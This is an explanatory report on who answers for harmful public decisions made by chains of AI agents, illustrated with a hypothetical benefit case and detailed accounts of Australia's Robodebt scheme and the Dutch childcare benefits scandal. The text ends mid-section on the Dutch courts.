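# Assigning responsibility when a chain of AI agents produces a harmful public decision

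## What does it mean for a chain of AI agents to make a public decision?

Public bodies decide who receives a disability grant, who may stay in a country and how many hours of home care a person gets. For decades they have used software for parts of this work. A database supplies the records, a matching program compares them with records elsewhere, a rule or a score sorts the claims, and an official signs the decision. Recently, suppliers and some governments have begun to build these processes from AI agents. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions towards a goal, such as querying a database or passing a finding to another agent. When a decision made this way harms someone, administrative law and data protection law mostly determine who must answer for it and what an appeal can examine. Administrative law governs how public bodies use their powers, and data protection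 law governs how organisations handle information about people. Computer scientists have worked on the narrower problem of finding the step at which a system of several agents went wrong.

### Agents, chains and handoffs

There is no generally accepted definition of an AI agent. CNIL's *Agentic AI* (2026), an article from the French data protection authority, cites around ten competing definitions in one report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Most of them focus on action. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a joint paper by four UK regulators, also uses action to distinguish agents from assistants. An assistant only looks things up, while an agent uses what it finds to plan and act repeatedly until it has finished a task of several steps. The regulators' definition does not require a large language model, the kind of AI model that generates text, and also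 covers rule-based software. This makes the line between agents and older automation less clear than marketing suggests.

In *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe the loop followed by agents that run on language models. At each step, the agent receives an observation, retrieves what seems relevant from its memory, and reasons about both to form a plan. It then selects an action, carries it out through a tool such as a database query, and stores the result in memory for the next step. They model the action as a draw from a probability distribution, so the same case can produce different actions on different runs.

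A chain is the sequence of agents, databases, rules and people that a case passes through before a decision is made. A handoff is the point where one component's output becomes the next component's input. The deployer is the public agency that uses the system, and a supplier is a company or another public body that provides a model, dataset or software. An automated decision is one that software makes wholly or mainly, though the exact threshold differs between laws. A person in the chain may have a power of override, which is the power to replace the software's result with a different one. The Australian government's *Agentic AI addendum* lists payments and entitlements among the sensitive actions that a human approves beforehand.

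Many chains in public administration begin with data matching, which means linking records about a person in different databases. This is easy if both databases carry the same reliable identity number. If they don't, the program compares names, birth dates and addresses and scores how likely two records are to describe the same person. Somebody has to choose the score above which the system treats the records as a match. A lower cutoff finds more of the real matches but also mixes together more records of different people.

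### Maria Silva's grant

In a hypothetical case, Maria Silva receives a disability grant that stops when the recipient has a job. A matching agent searches a payroll register and links her, with a confidence of 0.72, to another Maria Silva who has a job. An eligibility agent receives only the words "employed: yes" and finds her ineligible. A letter agent then drafts a letter saying that the grant will end because she has a job. The case goes to an official, who spends 12 seconds on each case like it and approves 300 in an hour.

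If the matching agent's scores are well calibrated (many are not), a confidence of 0.72 means that 28 of every 100 such links join the wrong people. Nobody downstream could know that, because the first handoff left out the score. Artzt and deVadoss describe the general pattern in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, where downstream agents may treat an upstream fault as fact and act on it irreversibly before any human looks at the whole chain.

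No later component clearly malfunctioned. The eligibility agent applied the rule correctly to a false statement. The letter agent accurately described a finding that was wrong. The official could override the recommendation, but had only about enough time to read it and a name. Maria sees only the letter, which mentions neither the payroll register nor the other Maria Silva, so she can reply that she has no job but can't point to the mistake.

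### How errors add up

A chain somewhat longer than Maria's might have five automated steps before the official, each right 98% of the time. The chance that a case passes through all five without an error is 0.98^5, or 90.4%. Of 10,000 cases, about 961 would contain at least one error, although any single step would go wrong in only 200. An official who approves 300 cases an hour would approve about 29 that contain an error. The number of wrong decisions could be lower, because some errors, such as a misspelt street name, may not change the outcome.

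The multiplication assumes that errors are independent, meaning that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another. There are good reasons to doubt this for agents. If all five run on the same language model, and the model misreads a certain kind of payslip, their errors will tend to fall on the same people. At the extreme, all five steps fail on the same 200 cases out of 10,000. If the errors never coincide, they spread over 1,000 cases. So if each step is right 98% of the time, between 200 and 1,000 cases in 10,000 will have an error, and the independent figure of 961 is near the top of that range.

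Dependence can therefore make the count look better, but it makes checking less effective. Suppose a step errs 200 times in 10,000, and an agency adds a second agent that misses 2% of the errors it checks. If its misses are unrelated to what caused the errors, about four errors will remain. But if the checker runs on the same model and shares the blind spot that caused the errors, it might miss all 200.

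In another kind of dependence, which Maria's case illustrates, one early error makes the later outputs wrong as well. Qi and colleagues note that a local mistake, such as a hallucinated fact or a misrouted message, can spread through successive rounds until its origin is hidden. This doesn't change the number of clean cases, which depends only on how each step performs when every earlier step was right. But it makes component tests misleading. An eligibility agent's 98% score on correct inputs doesn't measure how it handles incorrect inputs like Maria's.

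### What "responsible" can mean

People who ask who was responsible for Maria's loss may be asking any of four things.

They may want to know who or what caused the harm, in the sense that she would have kept her grant if that person or system had acted differently. The matching agent is a cause, and so are whoever let a score of 0.72 count as a match, the designer who reduced the match to a yes or a no, and the official. It is easy to be a cause in this sense, and software can be one.

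Being answerable for a decision means having a duty to explain, defend and correct it, whether or not one also has to pay. A body can be answerable for a mistake it did not cause. For example, if the payroll register had contained a false entry, the grant agency might still have to correct Maria's case. Software cannot be answerable in this sense because it has no duties that a court could enforce.

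Liability is the legal obligation to compensate someone or bear a penalty, and it can exist without answerability, or answerability without it. An agency might have to restore the grant but owe Maria nothing for the flat she lost in the meantime. A supplier might owe the agency money under their contract but owe Maria no explanation.

Moral blame depends on what a person knew or should have known, and on what they could have done about it. The official who spent 12 seconds on the case is probably less to blame than a manager who set that pace after seeing the error rate. It is also possible that nobody did anything very bad.

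The DRCF paper uses the phrase "many hands problem" for the way accountability fragments between those who build a model, those who build a system on it and those who deploy the system. The UK regulators nonetheless hold that an agent's autonomy does not reduce an organisation's responsibility for obeying the law. Artzt and deVadoss go further and argue that an organisation that lets an agent act without prior human review should carry the legal duties that follow from that delegation, and that it should matter less whether a human is nominally involved somewhere in the process. This is an attractive way to decide who should be answerable, but it does little to establish which component caused the error, which an agency needs to know to prevent similar errors.

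### Two kinds of appeal

In merits review, the reviewer decides the case afresh and can substitute a new decision. Maria could show a tribunal that she has never worked for the employer listed in the payroll register. The tribunal could restore her grant on that evidence without learning which agent made the mistake.

In judicial review, a court examines whether the decision was lawful, not whether it was the best. The judge asks, for instance, whether the agency had the power to do what it did, whether it followed a fair procedure and whether it considered what the law required it to consider. If the decision was unlawful, the court usually sets it aside and the agency decides again. The agency may use the same chain of AI agents to do so, unless something else changes.

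### Who uses agents in 2026

Public bodies use AI widely, but they use AI agents much less. OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that 27 of 36 member countries used AI in public services. Its data are mostly for 2023 and 2024 and exclude Germany and the United States. Generative AI, which produces text and other content, was used mainly for lower-risk work such as drafting and search. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses of AI in the US federal government in 2025. The count includes all types of AI, and nearly 60% of the uses with a known stage were pilots or had not yet been deployed. Tools simpler than agents can already have large effects. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, a decision support system helped cut the average processing time for claims from 141 days to 81, according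 to FedTech's *The AI Use That’s Producing Results for Federal Agencies* (2026).

The clearest official example of a working system that its owner describes as agentic comes from the UK. The Competition and Markets Authority, one of the four regulators in the DRCF, has built and deployed agentic AI that checks online shopping journeys for drip pricing, the practice of adding fees late in a purchase. The system finds leads for investigators and does not decide anybody's claim. The UK government also plans to trial an agent that helps people with jobs and training. Its announcement, *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*, gives late 2027 as the earliest date for a national rollout, and AI News' *Anthropic selected to build government AI assistant pilot* identifies Anthropic as the supplier.

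American pilots bring AI closer to decisions about benefits. Government Technology (2026) describes a pilot by Anthropic and the non-profit Code for America in which AI tools may answer caseworkers' policy questions, draft letters and help review eligibility documents. Missouri and the federal health department are testing a Google service for government that leaves consequential decisions to employees, according to EconoTimes' *Google Starts Private Preview of AI Service for Select U.S. Agencies* (2026).

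The United Arab Emirates has the boldest target. ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) reports that the country aims to move half of government operations, services and tasks to agentic AI within two years. Faisal's *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (2026) reports that by November the Cabinet had approved a strategy and a shared platform on which federal bodies can build and run agents. A separate programme in Dubai will assess hundreds of possible uses across 33 government entities, according to The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026). These are commitments and plans, so they don't show how many cases agents handle today.

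Technology is probably not holding governments back. The DRCF paper cites the insurer Allianz, which already uses seven agents to process a single claim for spoiled food. Microsoft's *Improve benefits eligibility determination and distribution with AI automations* offers agencies a multi-agent design that runs from intake through verification and eligibility to payment, which is Maria's chain with a payment step added. In *The Agentic State*, advocates Ilves, Kilian and colleagues (2025) go further and imagine back-office agents that decide cases against performance targets and pass only unusual ones to a person.

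None of these accounts describes agents that end someone's benefit without an official's approval, but the public record is too thin to conclude that no such system exists. Only 6 of the 36 countries in the OECD survey keep an open register of government algorithms. US agencies have to publish inventories of their AI uses, following instructions from OMB, the White House budget office. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) includes a question on whether people affected by a deployed "high-impact" system can appeal its outcome. Yet Brookings found that more than 85% of the entries for such systems lacked some of the required information on managing risk. A use counts as high-impact only if the AI output is the "principal basis" for a decision. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* (2026), the computer scientist Sorelle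 Friedler said this can be very hard to judge when the AI informs a human process. A chain of agents makes it harder. Maria's agency, for example, could say that the official's approval was the principal basis for ending her grant.

### What agents add to older automation

Most of the court cases on record concern simpler automation. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that used averaged income figures to calculate welfare debts, ran on data matching and arithmetic. Much of what went wrong in such cases can also go wrong with agents. Maria's story could have happened without a language model. A database query could have made the false link, a yes/no field could have left out the doubt, and a hurried official could have signed. But older systems generally gave the same output for the same input, so proving a rule wrong in one person's case proved it wrong for everyone the agency applied it to.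 That inference is weaker with agents because of how they communicate and how they run.

Older programs mostly passed fixed fields to one another, while agents can pass free text. This could have helped Maria, since a note such as "possible match, moderate confidence, birth date not checked" would have preserved the doubt. But the next agent has to interpret the note, and may drop the qualification or read "possible" as "confirmed". A reviewer then has to establish both what one agent wrote and how the next interpreted it.

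An agent's outputs can also vary from run to run. Human decisions vary too. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) describe American unemployment insurance under heavy caseloads as "benefits roulette", in which the result may depend more on the adjudicator than on the facts. Agents should therefore be compared with officials as they are, and might well be more consistent. But variation makes it hard to prove on appeal how a decision was made. If a reviewer runs Maria's case again and the agent finds her eligible, that does not show what happened the first time, and an explanation that the agent generates afterwards is a new output, not a record of the earlier run.

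Finally, a supplier can update the model an agent runs on while the agency's own rules stay the same. A claim that failed in March might then succeed in June with no change in the law or the evidence. Brookings contrasts AI systems with a traditional database query, whose logic administrators can trace step by step. If the supplier has withdrawn the March version and nobody kept a log, a reviewer may have no way to trace the March decision and can test only the newer version.

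## How did Robodebt produce unlawful debts, and who answered for it?

Robodebt is the popular name for an automated system that the Australian government used from July 2015 to November 2019 to find overpaid benefits and demand the money back. It used no AI. The decision chain was short and every case went through nearly the same calculation, so responsibility should have been relatively easy to settle. The Department of Human Services, since succeeded by Services Australia, ran the system and paid benefits through an agency called Centrelink. The Department of Social Services handled benefits law and policy.

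### From tax record to debt collector

Australian benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, so recipients had to report those earnings to Centrelink every fortnight. The tax office held the pay that employers reported for the whole year. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the Federal Court judgment approving the settlement of the first class action, explained how the system combined the two records.

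The system divided the tax office's income figure evenly among the fortnights under review and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the system automatically sent a letter. The recipient had to confirm or update the income information by a deadline, or the government would rely on the tax office's figure.

If the recipient sent nothing, or not enough to explain the discrepancy, the system treated the evenly spread income as the person's actual earnings, calculated a lower benefit and sent a second letter demanding the difference. To disprove the debt, people needed payslips, bank statements or a statement from a former employer, sometimes for work done years earlier. The scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that reported in 2023.

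Failing to respond was therefore enough to create a debt, and many recipients did not respond. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes a pilot on 2,600 recipients in May and June 2015. About 60% of them did not respond to attempts to contact them, far more than the scheme's budget had assumed. The main programme began on 1 July.

When people didn't pay in time, the government could take the money from their tax refunds or bank accounts, sue them or add a penalty. It also used private debt collectors. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) reports that Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, lost $11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017.

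In 2017, after heavy public criticism, the minister for Human Services, Alan Tudge, had a manual step added before the system could calculate a debt by averaging. This made the process less automatic but did not change the method. Over the next three financial years, between 52% and 66% of the debts still relied on averaging.

### A debt of 2,894 dollars that nobody owed

In a hypothetical case, a casual worker earns 1,000 dollars in each of 13 fortnights, then gets no more shifts and lives on benefits for the other 13. She reports all of this correctly. Her employer still lists her as an employee, so the tax office has a record of one job that lasted all year and paid 13,000 dollars. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is 500 dollars a fortnight.

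Suppose that the first 104 dollars of fortnightly earnings don't affect her benefit, that each dollar from 104 to 254 reduces it by 50 cents, and that each dollar above 254 reduces it by 60 cents. (These are roughly the rates for Newstart, the main unemployment payment at the time. Different rates would change the size of the debt but not the mistake.) At an assumed income of 500 dollars, her benefit should have been lower by

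0.50 × (254 − 104) + 0.60 × (500 − 254) = 75 + 147.60 = 222.60 dollars a fortnight.

Over 13 fortnights on benefit, that makes a debt of $2,893.80. The averaged amounts add up to her correct income for the year, but they are wrong for all 26 fortnights. She earned nothing in any fortnight for which she was paid a benefit, so she owes nothing.

If her employer had recorded that the job ended halfway through the year, and the system had averaged her pay over only those 13 fortnights, it would have calculated 1,000 dollars for each of them, nothing afterwards and no debt. Averaging also gave the right answer for people on a steady wage, which probably made the method easier to defend.

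But few recipients had a steady wage. The Conversation's *Why Robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* reports that about 783,000 people were receiving Newstart at the start of 2015–16, about 500,000 joined during the year and 325,000 left. Almost nobody with earnings had completely stable ones. According to the Attorney-General’s Department, Human Services' own analysis in 2014, before the launch, found that just over 95% of the debts it calculated by averaging differed from the amounts that staff reached manually.

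### Why the debts were unlawful

Under the Social Security Act, a person owes a debt if they received a payment they were not entitled to. Entitlement depended on fortnightly income, so the government needed some evidence of what the person had earned in the relevant fortnights. A yearly total is evidence of that only if there is reason to think the earnings were steady.

The Royal Commission found that the Act allowed averaging in limited circumstances. Before Robodebt, officials rarely used it, and usually did so with the recipient's agreement and alongside other information that made the result believable. Robodebt used the average without that other information.

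Officials defended averaging as a "last resort" for people who had not replied, and the chief lawyer at Human Services argued in 2018 that a decision-maker may rely on the best evidence available at the time. This argument has some merit, since an agency can't wait forever for a payslip. The Commission answered that the best available evidence must still be capable of supporting the decision. If the worker in the example ignores the letter, the agency knows no more about her fortnightly earnings than it did before it wrote to her.

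The first court orders came in November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato. With the government's consent, the Federal Court declared the demand for her alleged debt invalid because the information before the decision-maker could not have satisfied them that she owed it. Those orders covered only Amato, but in 2021 Murphy made a declaration that covered the whole class. A debt decision was invalid if the person's benefit depended on fortnightly income and the government relied only on averaged tax office data, without evidence of steady earnings, to assume that the person had earned more than they reported.

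A person may still owe money even if an official's decision about the debt was invalid. The government argued that some people really had been overpaid and that it could keep their money even though its original reason for taking it was bad. About 202,000 people had debts that rested mostly on payslips and bank statements they had supplied after a Robodebt letter. Their lawyers argued that the unlawful start made the later steps unlawful too. Murphy thought this argument would probably fail, but the case settled before any court decided it. The same argument could arise with AI agents if a false match leads an agency to ask for documents and the documents show a real debt.

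### The rulings that changed nothing

Recipients could ask for merits review, and some won. Murphy counted about 29 decisions up to 30 May 2017 in which the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected averaging as a basis for a debt, but the scheme ran for another two and a half years after that.

This was possible because a tribunal that decides a case afresh replaces only the decision in that case. Unlike a court's ruling on the law, its decision doesn't bind the agency in later cases. Human Services could correct the debt of a person who won and keep averaging everyone else's income. It could also have appealed to the tribunal's second tier, which would have made the cases public. According to the Royal Commission, as reported in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the lack of appeals protected the government from the bad publicity that would have followed if people had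 known the content and number of the rulings.

A ruling of 8 March 2017 was especially clear that averaging gave too little evidence for a debt. An internal summary at Human Services recorded that there were no grounds for appeal. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official in charge of internal reviews later admitted she had never read the ruling. She also accepted before the Commission that not appealing amounted to admitting the ruling was correct. The department thus accepted the ruling in one person's case but did not apply it to others with the same kind of debt.

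Two recipients then sought judicial review. One, known in the proceedings as Ms Masterton, applied to the Federal Court on 4 February 2019, and five days later Human Services recalculated her debt. Amato applied in June. The Commission concluded that the government took steps in both cases to avoid a ruling on averaging. By late March, the government's solicitors had written in draft advice that Masterton had good prospects of winning. The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser on such questions, delivered an opinion on 24 September, but the responsible minister did not learn of it until 29 October. On 19 November the minister announced that the government would stop raising debts solely by averaging, and the court made the Amato orders eight days later.

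In Murphy's view, the government could have spared many people hardship and distress by either following the tribunal's decisions or appealing them to a court. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* now quotes this passage to other agencies. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that senior officials receive tribunal rulings that raise significant legal issues, and that the tribunal's successor publish first-instance social security decisions with important legal conclusions. These measures would make such rulings harder to overlook, but an agency could still choose to ignore them until a court ruled.

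### Ministers, officials and lawyers

The Commission had the power to question ministers and officials and read their emails, so it could trace how the scheme continued despite its own lawyers' advice. It could make findings about people but could not punish them.

Lawyers at Social Services advised in 2014 that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the law. In January 2015, officials there again advised strongly against the proposal. Human Services responded by removing the words "smoothing", "averaging" and "apportioning" from its brief, along with the reference to the need for legislation. By March, the submission to a Cabinet committee claimed that the way the government assessed income would not change. The Commission found that this was likely to mislead ministers who didn't know the history, and that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had deliberately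 set out to mislead Cabinet. It also found that the head of his department knew the submission was misleading and stayed silent. She called her failure to correct it an oversight.

Scott Morrison, the minister for Social Services at the time and later prime minister, had signed a brief in February 2015 that mentioned the need for legislation. The Commission found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the later submission contradicted the brief. It also found that two later ministers for Human Services had acted wrongly. Tudge had abused his power by using information about recipients in the media to discourage complaints, and Stuart Robert had publicly cited accuracy figures that he knew could not be right. But the Commission accepted that Marise Payne, who was minister for Human Services in 2015, was entitled to rely on the assurance in the submission. It said her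 wider responsibility for her department's actions was a matter for Parliament and voters.

Some lawyers gave bad advice, and officials did not act on good advice from others. In early 2018, a new head of Human Services asked about a critical tribunal decision, "Did we make an error?" The chief lawyer replied that the department had not, and later assured her that the scheme was lawful. The Commission found no reasonable basis for that confidence. In August 2018, officials at Social Services obtained draft advice from an outside law firm and paid for it, but they never had it finalised, and the scheme kept raising debts for more than a year.

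The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, could have been an effective check. In February 2017 the Ombudsman's office asked Social Services about the legal basis for averaging. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary, decided to withhold the 2014 advice. After learning from Human Services that the original plan had needed new legislation, the office asked again. Social Services then handed over the 2014 advice along with newer advice that contradicted it, and falsely said that Human Services had changed the process to meet the earlier concerns. The Ombudsman's report in April gave weight to an assurance from the head of Social Services that the scheme was lawful, and both departments then cited the report to defend the scheme.

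In 2019 the Ombudsman removed a section on legality from another report under pressure from the head of Human Services. The Commission judged that the Ombudsman's office had been ineffective as well as deceived. It recommended that officials be legally required to help with the Ombudsman's investigations and that the office log its communications with the agencies it investigates.

### Sanctions

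Later inquiries found breaches of conduct rules but led to no criminal charges. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees the conduct of officials, found that 12 current and former public servants, including two former department heads, had breached the service's code of conduct. Such findings have limited force against people who have left, since an agency can't demote a former employee. To address this, the Royal Commission had recommended a power to make disciplinary declarations against former employees and agency heads.

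The Royal Commission also referred six people, Morrison and five officials, to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*. The NACC at first declined to investigate, saying that the Royal Commission had already fully explored their conduct and that the NACC itself could not impose sanctions, Curtis reported in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*. It later opened an investigation in April 2025, took evidence from more than 40 witnesses and published its report on 11 March 2026.

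The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* finds that two people engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell intentionally misled officials at Social Services while the Cabinet submission was being prepared, and Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The NACC cleared the other four of corruption. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because the admissible evidence was not enough to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Key admissions made during the investigation are not admissible in criminal proceedings.

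The NACC attributed Morrison's failure to realise that the advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. Morrison (2026) argued in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* that the NACC had rejected key findings of the Royal Commission. The two bodies seem to differ about how much he was to blame. But the NACC's conclusion on corruption does not by itself refute the Royal Commission's criticism, because a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt.

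### The people and the money

Published figures for the number of people affected range from under 400,000 to almost 650,000, mainly because they cover different groups. Murphy found that the government unlawfully asserted at least $1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people, and collected about $751 million from roughly 381,000 of them. The class action had about 648,000 members because it also included the 202,000 people whose debts were mostly based on their own documents. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a figure of more than 500,000 victims, which matches none of these groups.

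In 2020 the government promised to cancel the averaged debts and refund what it had collected. The 2021 settlement added 112 million dollars, including legal costs. About 394,000 people were due a share, an average of less than 300 dollars each. The payment was mostly a substitute for interest on money the government had held unlawfully. Murphy considered the negligence claims weak and doubted that the government owed recipients the duty of care they alleged.

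Gordon Legal, the law firm that ran the class action, appealed this settlement in September 2024, after the Royal Commission had reported. The government agreed to a new one in 2025, worth 548.5 million dollars according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). This includes 475 million in compensation, up to 60 million for administration and up to 13.5 million for legal costs, according to SBS's *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement*. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the court approved it on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people had registered, so the average payment would be about 3,800 dollars. People who missed the 6 March deadline get nothing from the new settlement.

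Estimates of what Robodebt cost the government also differ. The Royal Commission put the net cost at about 565 million dollars, after subtracting 406 million in savings from 971 million in costs. The budget had predicted savings of 4.77 billion. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) gives a cost of more than 2.4 billion. That is close to the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements, although the government had collected less than half of the cancelled debts.

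### An obvious cause, and no obvious culprit

The fault could be found without a technical investigation, because it was in one step, anyone with a set of payslips could demonstrate it, and Human Services had measured it before the launch. Yet in 2021 Murphy could say only that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable. He saw little evidence that they actually knew the scheme was unlawful, and remarked that a stuff-up is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. Two years later, the Royal Commission had the emails and found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. Murphy had mostly lacked a record of who knew what, and nothing in the software could have supplied one.

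Responsibility was open to dispute even at the first handoff, from the tax office to Human Services. The government submitted to the Commission that the tax office did not have to be certain how Human Services would use its data. The Commission doubted this. Tax officials may disclose such information only for permitted purposes, and it is hard to see how they could be satisfied that the purpose was permitted without knowing what the recipient would do with the data. An agency that supplies records to a chain of AI agents would face a similar difficulty, perhaps a worse one if the agents choose which records to use.

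Much of Robodebt could happen again with AI agents. An agency could still treat a person's failure to reply as proof of a debt, leave legal advice in draft, or accept a tribunal's ruling for one claimant only. But the older automation made the same error across cases, which helped its victims because a court could cover hundreds of thousands of debts with a single declaration. If AI agents had misjudged the same people's incomes in different ways, the victims' lawyers would first have had to show which cases shared an error.

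## How did the Dutch childcare benefits scandal happen, and why did the courts not stop it?

The Dutch tax administration wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents for repayment of childcare allowances and labelled many of them fraudsters. The scandal brought down the government in January 2021. Whereas Robodebt centred on one faulty calculation, the Dutch scandal involved a self-learning model, a blacklist, group investigations and a harsh reading of the law, and people still disagree about how much each contributed.

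The allowance covers part of what working parents spend on childcare, and they must pay the rest. About 583,000 households received it when Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority, investigated in 2020. Parents estimate their costs for the coming year, and the benefits office of the tax administration pays them an advance. Nearly everyone who applied got one, according to the *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) by the Venice Commission, a European advisory body on constitutional law. The office began to check past payments systematically only after 2009, so some parents received demands to repay several years of advances at once.

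### How parents came under suspicion

The benefits office used a risk classification model to choose which claims officials would examine. The model was trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications, and it scored new ones for their risk of being inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) dates the model to 2013 and reports that officials could not see what information had produced a score. As in Maria Silva's case, the people who received the result were not given the information they needed to doubt it.

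One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. AP found that the office used nationality in this way without a lawful basis from at least March 2016 to October 2018. The office also kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities. It should have deleted these in January 2014 but still held them for 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to the trade publication Computable.

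The blacklist was a separate register called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), or fraud signalling facility. Between November 2013 and February 2020, the tax administration used it to record data on at least 244,273 people and 30,000 business owners. The entries included proven fraud, suspicions and requests for information from other authorities. Staff consulted the FSV when assessing tax returns and benefit claims, building risk models and considering fines. An unproven suspicion could therefore influence several later decisions about the same person.

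The group investigations began after the public learned in 2013 that a criminal ring had recruited people to register in the Netherlands, claim benefits and leave. Under political pressure, the tax administration set up an anti-fraud team, CAF, which acted on tips from staff to investigate suspected "facilitators" of fraud. In the CAF 11 case, the team investigated a childminding agency in Eindhoven, and the benefits office stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents who used it. The team assumed that 80% of recipients were "bad" and 20% were "good".

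A 2017 report by the National Ombudsman described the harsh treatment of 232 families in this case. If the team's assumption had been right, about 46 of them would have lost their allowance despite being innocent. The investigation found no fraud.

### 300 euros short, 10,800 euros owed

A hypothetical family has an annual childcare bill of 12,000 euros. It receives an allowance of 10,800 euros and should pay the remaining 1,200, but can prove it paid only 900. The benefits office held that parents who could not prove full payment had no right to any allowance, so it would demand back all 10,800 euros, 36 times the 300-euro shortfall.

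Under a proportional rule, the family would repay only 270 euros. It can prove 11,700 euros of costs, and the allowance covered 90% of the bill, so it would keep 0.90 × 11,700 = 10,530 euros. Demands could go back five years, and if the family fell 300 euros short every year, it would have to repay 54,000 euros under the strict rule and 1,350 under the proportional rule.

Real cases could be nearly as disproportionate. In 2021 the Raad van State, the country's highest general administrative court, reviewed its own childcare cases. Its report, *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken*, lists one from January 2018 in which a parent could not account for 190 of 17,061 euros, as an example of how a shortfall of this size still led to a demand for thousands.

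The best-known provision behind the rule is Article 26 of the general law on income-related benefits. It required people to repay the entire amount to be recovered after a revision of their allowance, but it did not specify how large the revision should be. If the office had revised the hypothetical family's allowance to 10,530 euros, Article 26 would have required them to repay 270 euros. The harsh result also depended on reading the childcare law to mean that an incomplete payment reduced the allowance to zero.

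Another policy determined how quickly parents had to pay. Ordinary debtors could get a plan of 24 monthly instalments, after which the office did not collect the rest. A family that could afford 100 euros a month would pay 2,400 of the 10,800. But the office refused this plan to people it considered guilty of intent or gross negligence. It applied that label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. According to the Venice Commission, the label was unjustified in 94% of cases, because the office had not properly recorded a reason, had no clear evidence or had not told the parents its grounds.

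### How much was the model to blame?

The model automated the selection of claims, and the benefits office relied on automation to issue enormous numbers of decisions. But people chose the inputs, entered suspicions in the blacklist and decided which childminding agencies to investigate. People also chose the repayment rule, which would have been just as harsh if clerks had applied it by hand.

Amnesty International concluded that the use of nationality amounted to racial profiling. It also said that the tax authorities had to show that their fraud detection paid for itself, which encouraged them to recover as much money as possible whether or not the accusations were correct. But Amnesty called the model a "small but important" aspect of the scandal.

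Van Nispen (2024), who chaired a later parliamentary inquiry, emphasized the law, arguing that politicians had moved large financial risks onto families and had included no hardship clause to let officials depart from the rules. The chronology supports him. The courts accepted the strict rule in 2011, about two years before the date Amnesty gives for the model, and the model cannot have caused the many early demands that concerned allowances from 2005 to 2009.

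A simple calculation separates the effect of the biased model from that of the strict repayment rule. Suppose that 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 foreign parents claim the allowance, and that one in ten in each group is 300 euros short. The model sends 50 Dutch and 200 foreign claims to an official, who finds 5 and 20 shortfalls. Under the strict rule, the Dutch parents owe 54,000 euros in total and the foreign parents 216,000. Under the proportional rule, they owe 1,350 and 5,400. The foreign parents owe four times as much under either rule. An unbiased model would remove that disparity, but under the strict rule each family found to be short would still owe 10,800 euros.

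A self-learning model could also make such a disparity hard to notice. If the office recorded every unchecked claim as correct, its data would show faults in 2% of the foreign claims and 0.5% of the Dutch ones, even though the true rate was 10% in both groups. A model trained on this data would learn that nationality predicts faults.

Both problems could arise in a chain of AI agents. An eligibility agent could apply an unjust rule without error. The use of nationality might be harder to find than it was in the Dutch model, which had a yes/no input for citizenship that an investigator could look up. An agent that reads a whole case file could infer nationality from a person's name or birthplace, even if nobody had listed it as an input.

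### Why the courts upheld the rule

Parents could file an objection with the benefits office, then appeal to a district court, and finally to the judicial division of the Council of State (Raad van State). Between 2008 and 2020, the Council ruled in 1,591 childcare allowance cases. In about 1,000 of them, the office had reduced the allowance to zero.

The childcare law did not say what should happen to parents who could prove only part of their costs. The first cases, in 2011 and 2012, made a strict answer look reasonable. In one of them, the parents could account for only 1,600 of about 60,000 euros. Some district courts also saw strong signs at the time that childminding agencies and parents who used them were deliberately abusing the scheme. The Council accepted the office's reading and, from late 2012, regularly applied it to parents who could prove a substantial part of their costs.

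The office argued that parents would have no financial reason to pay their share if it reclaimed only the part they hadn't paid. This is a fair concern about a subsidy, and it supports some penalty, but not one of 36 times the shortfall.

Judges at the Rotterdam district court disagreed with the strict reading and applied a proportional one. They also wrote to the Council, which discussed the letter in 2014 but never replied. The Council's rulings did not address Rotterdam's arguments either.

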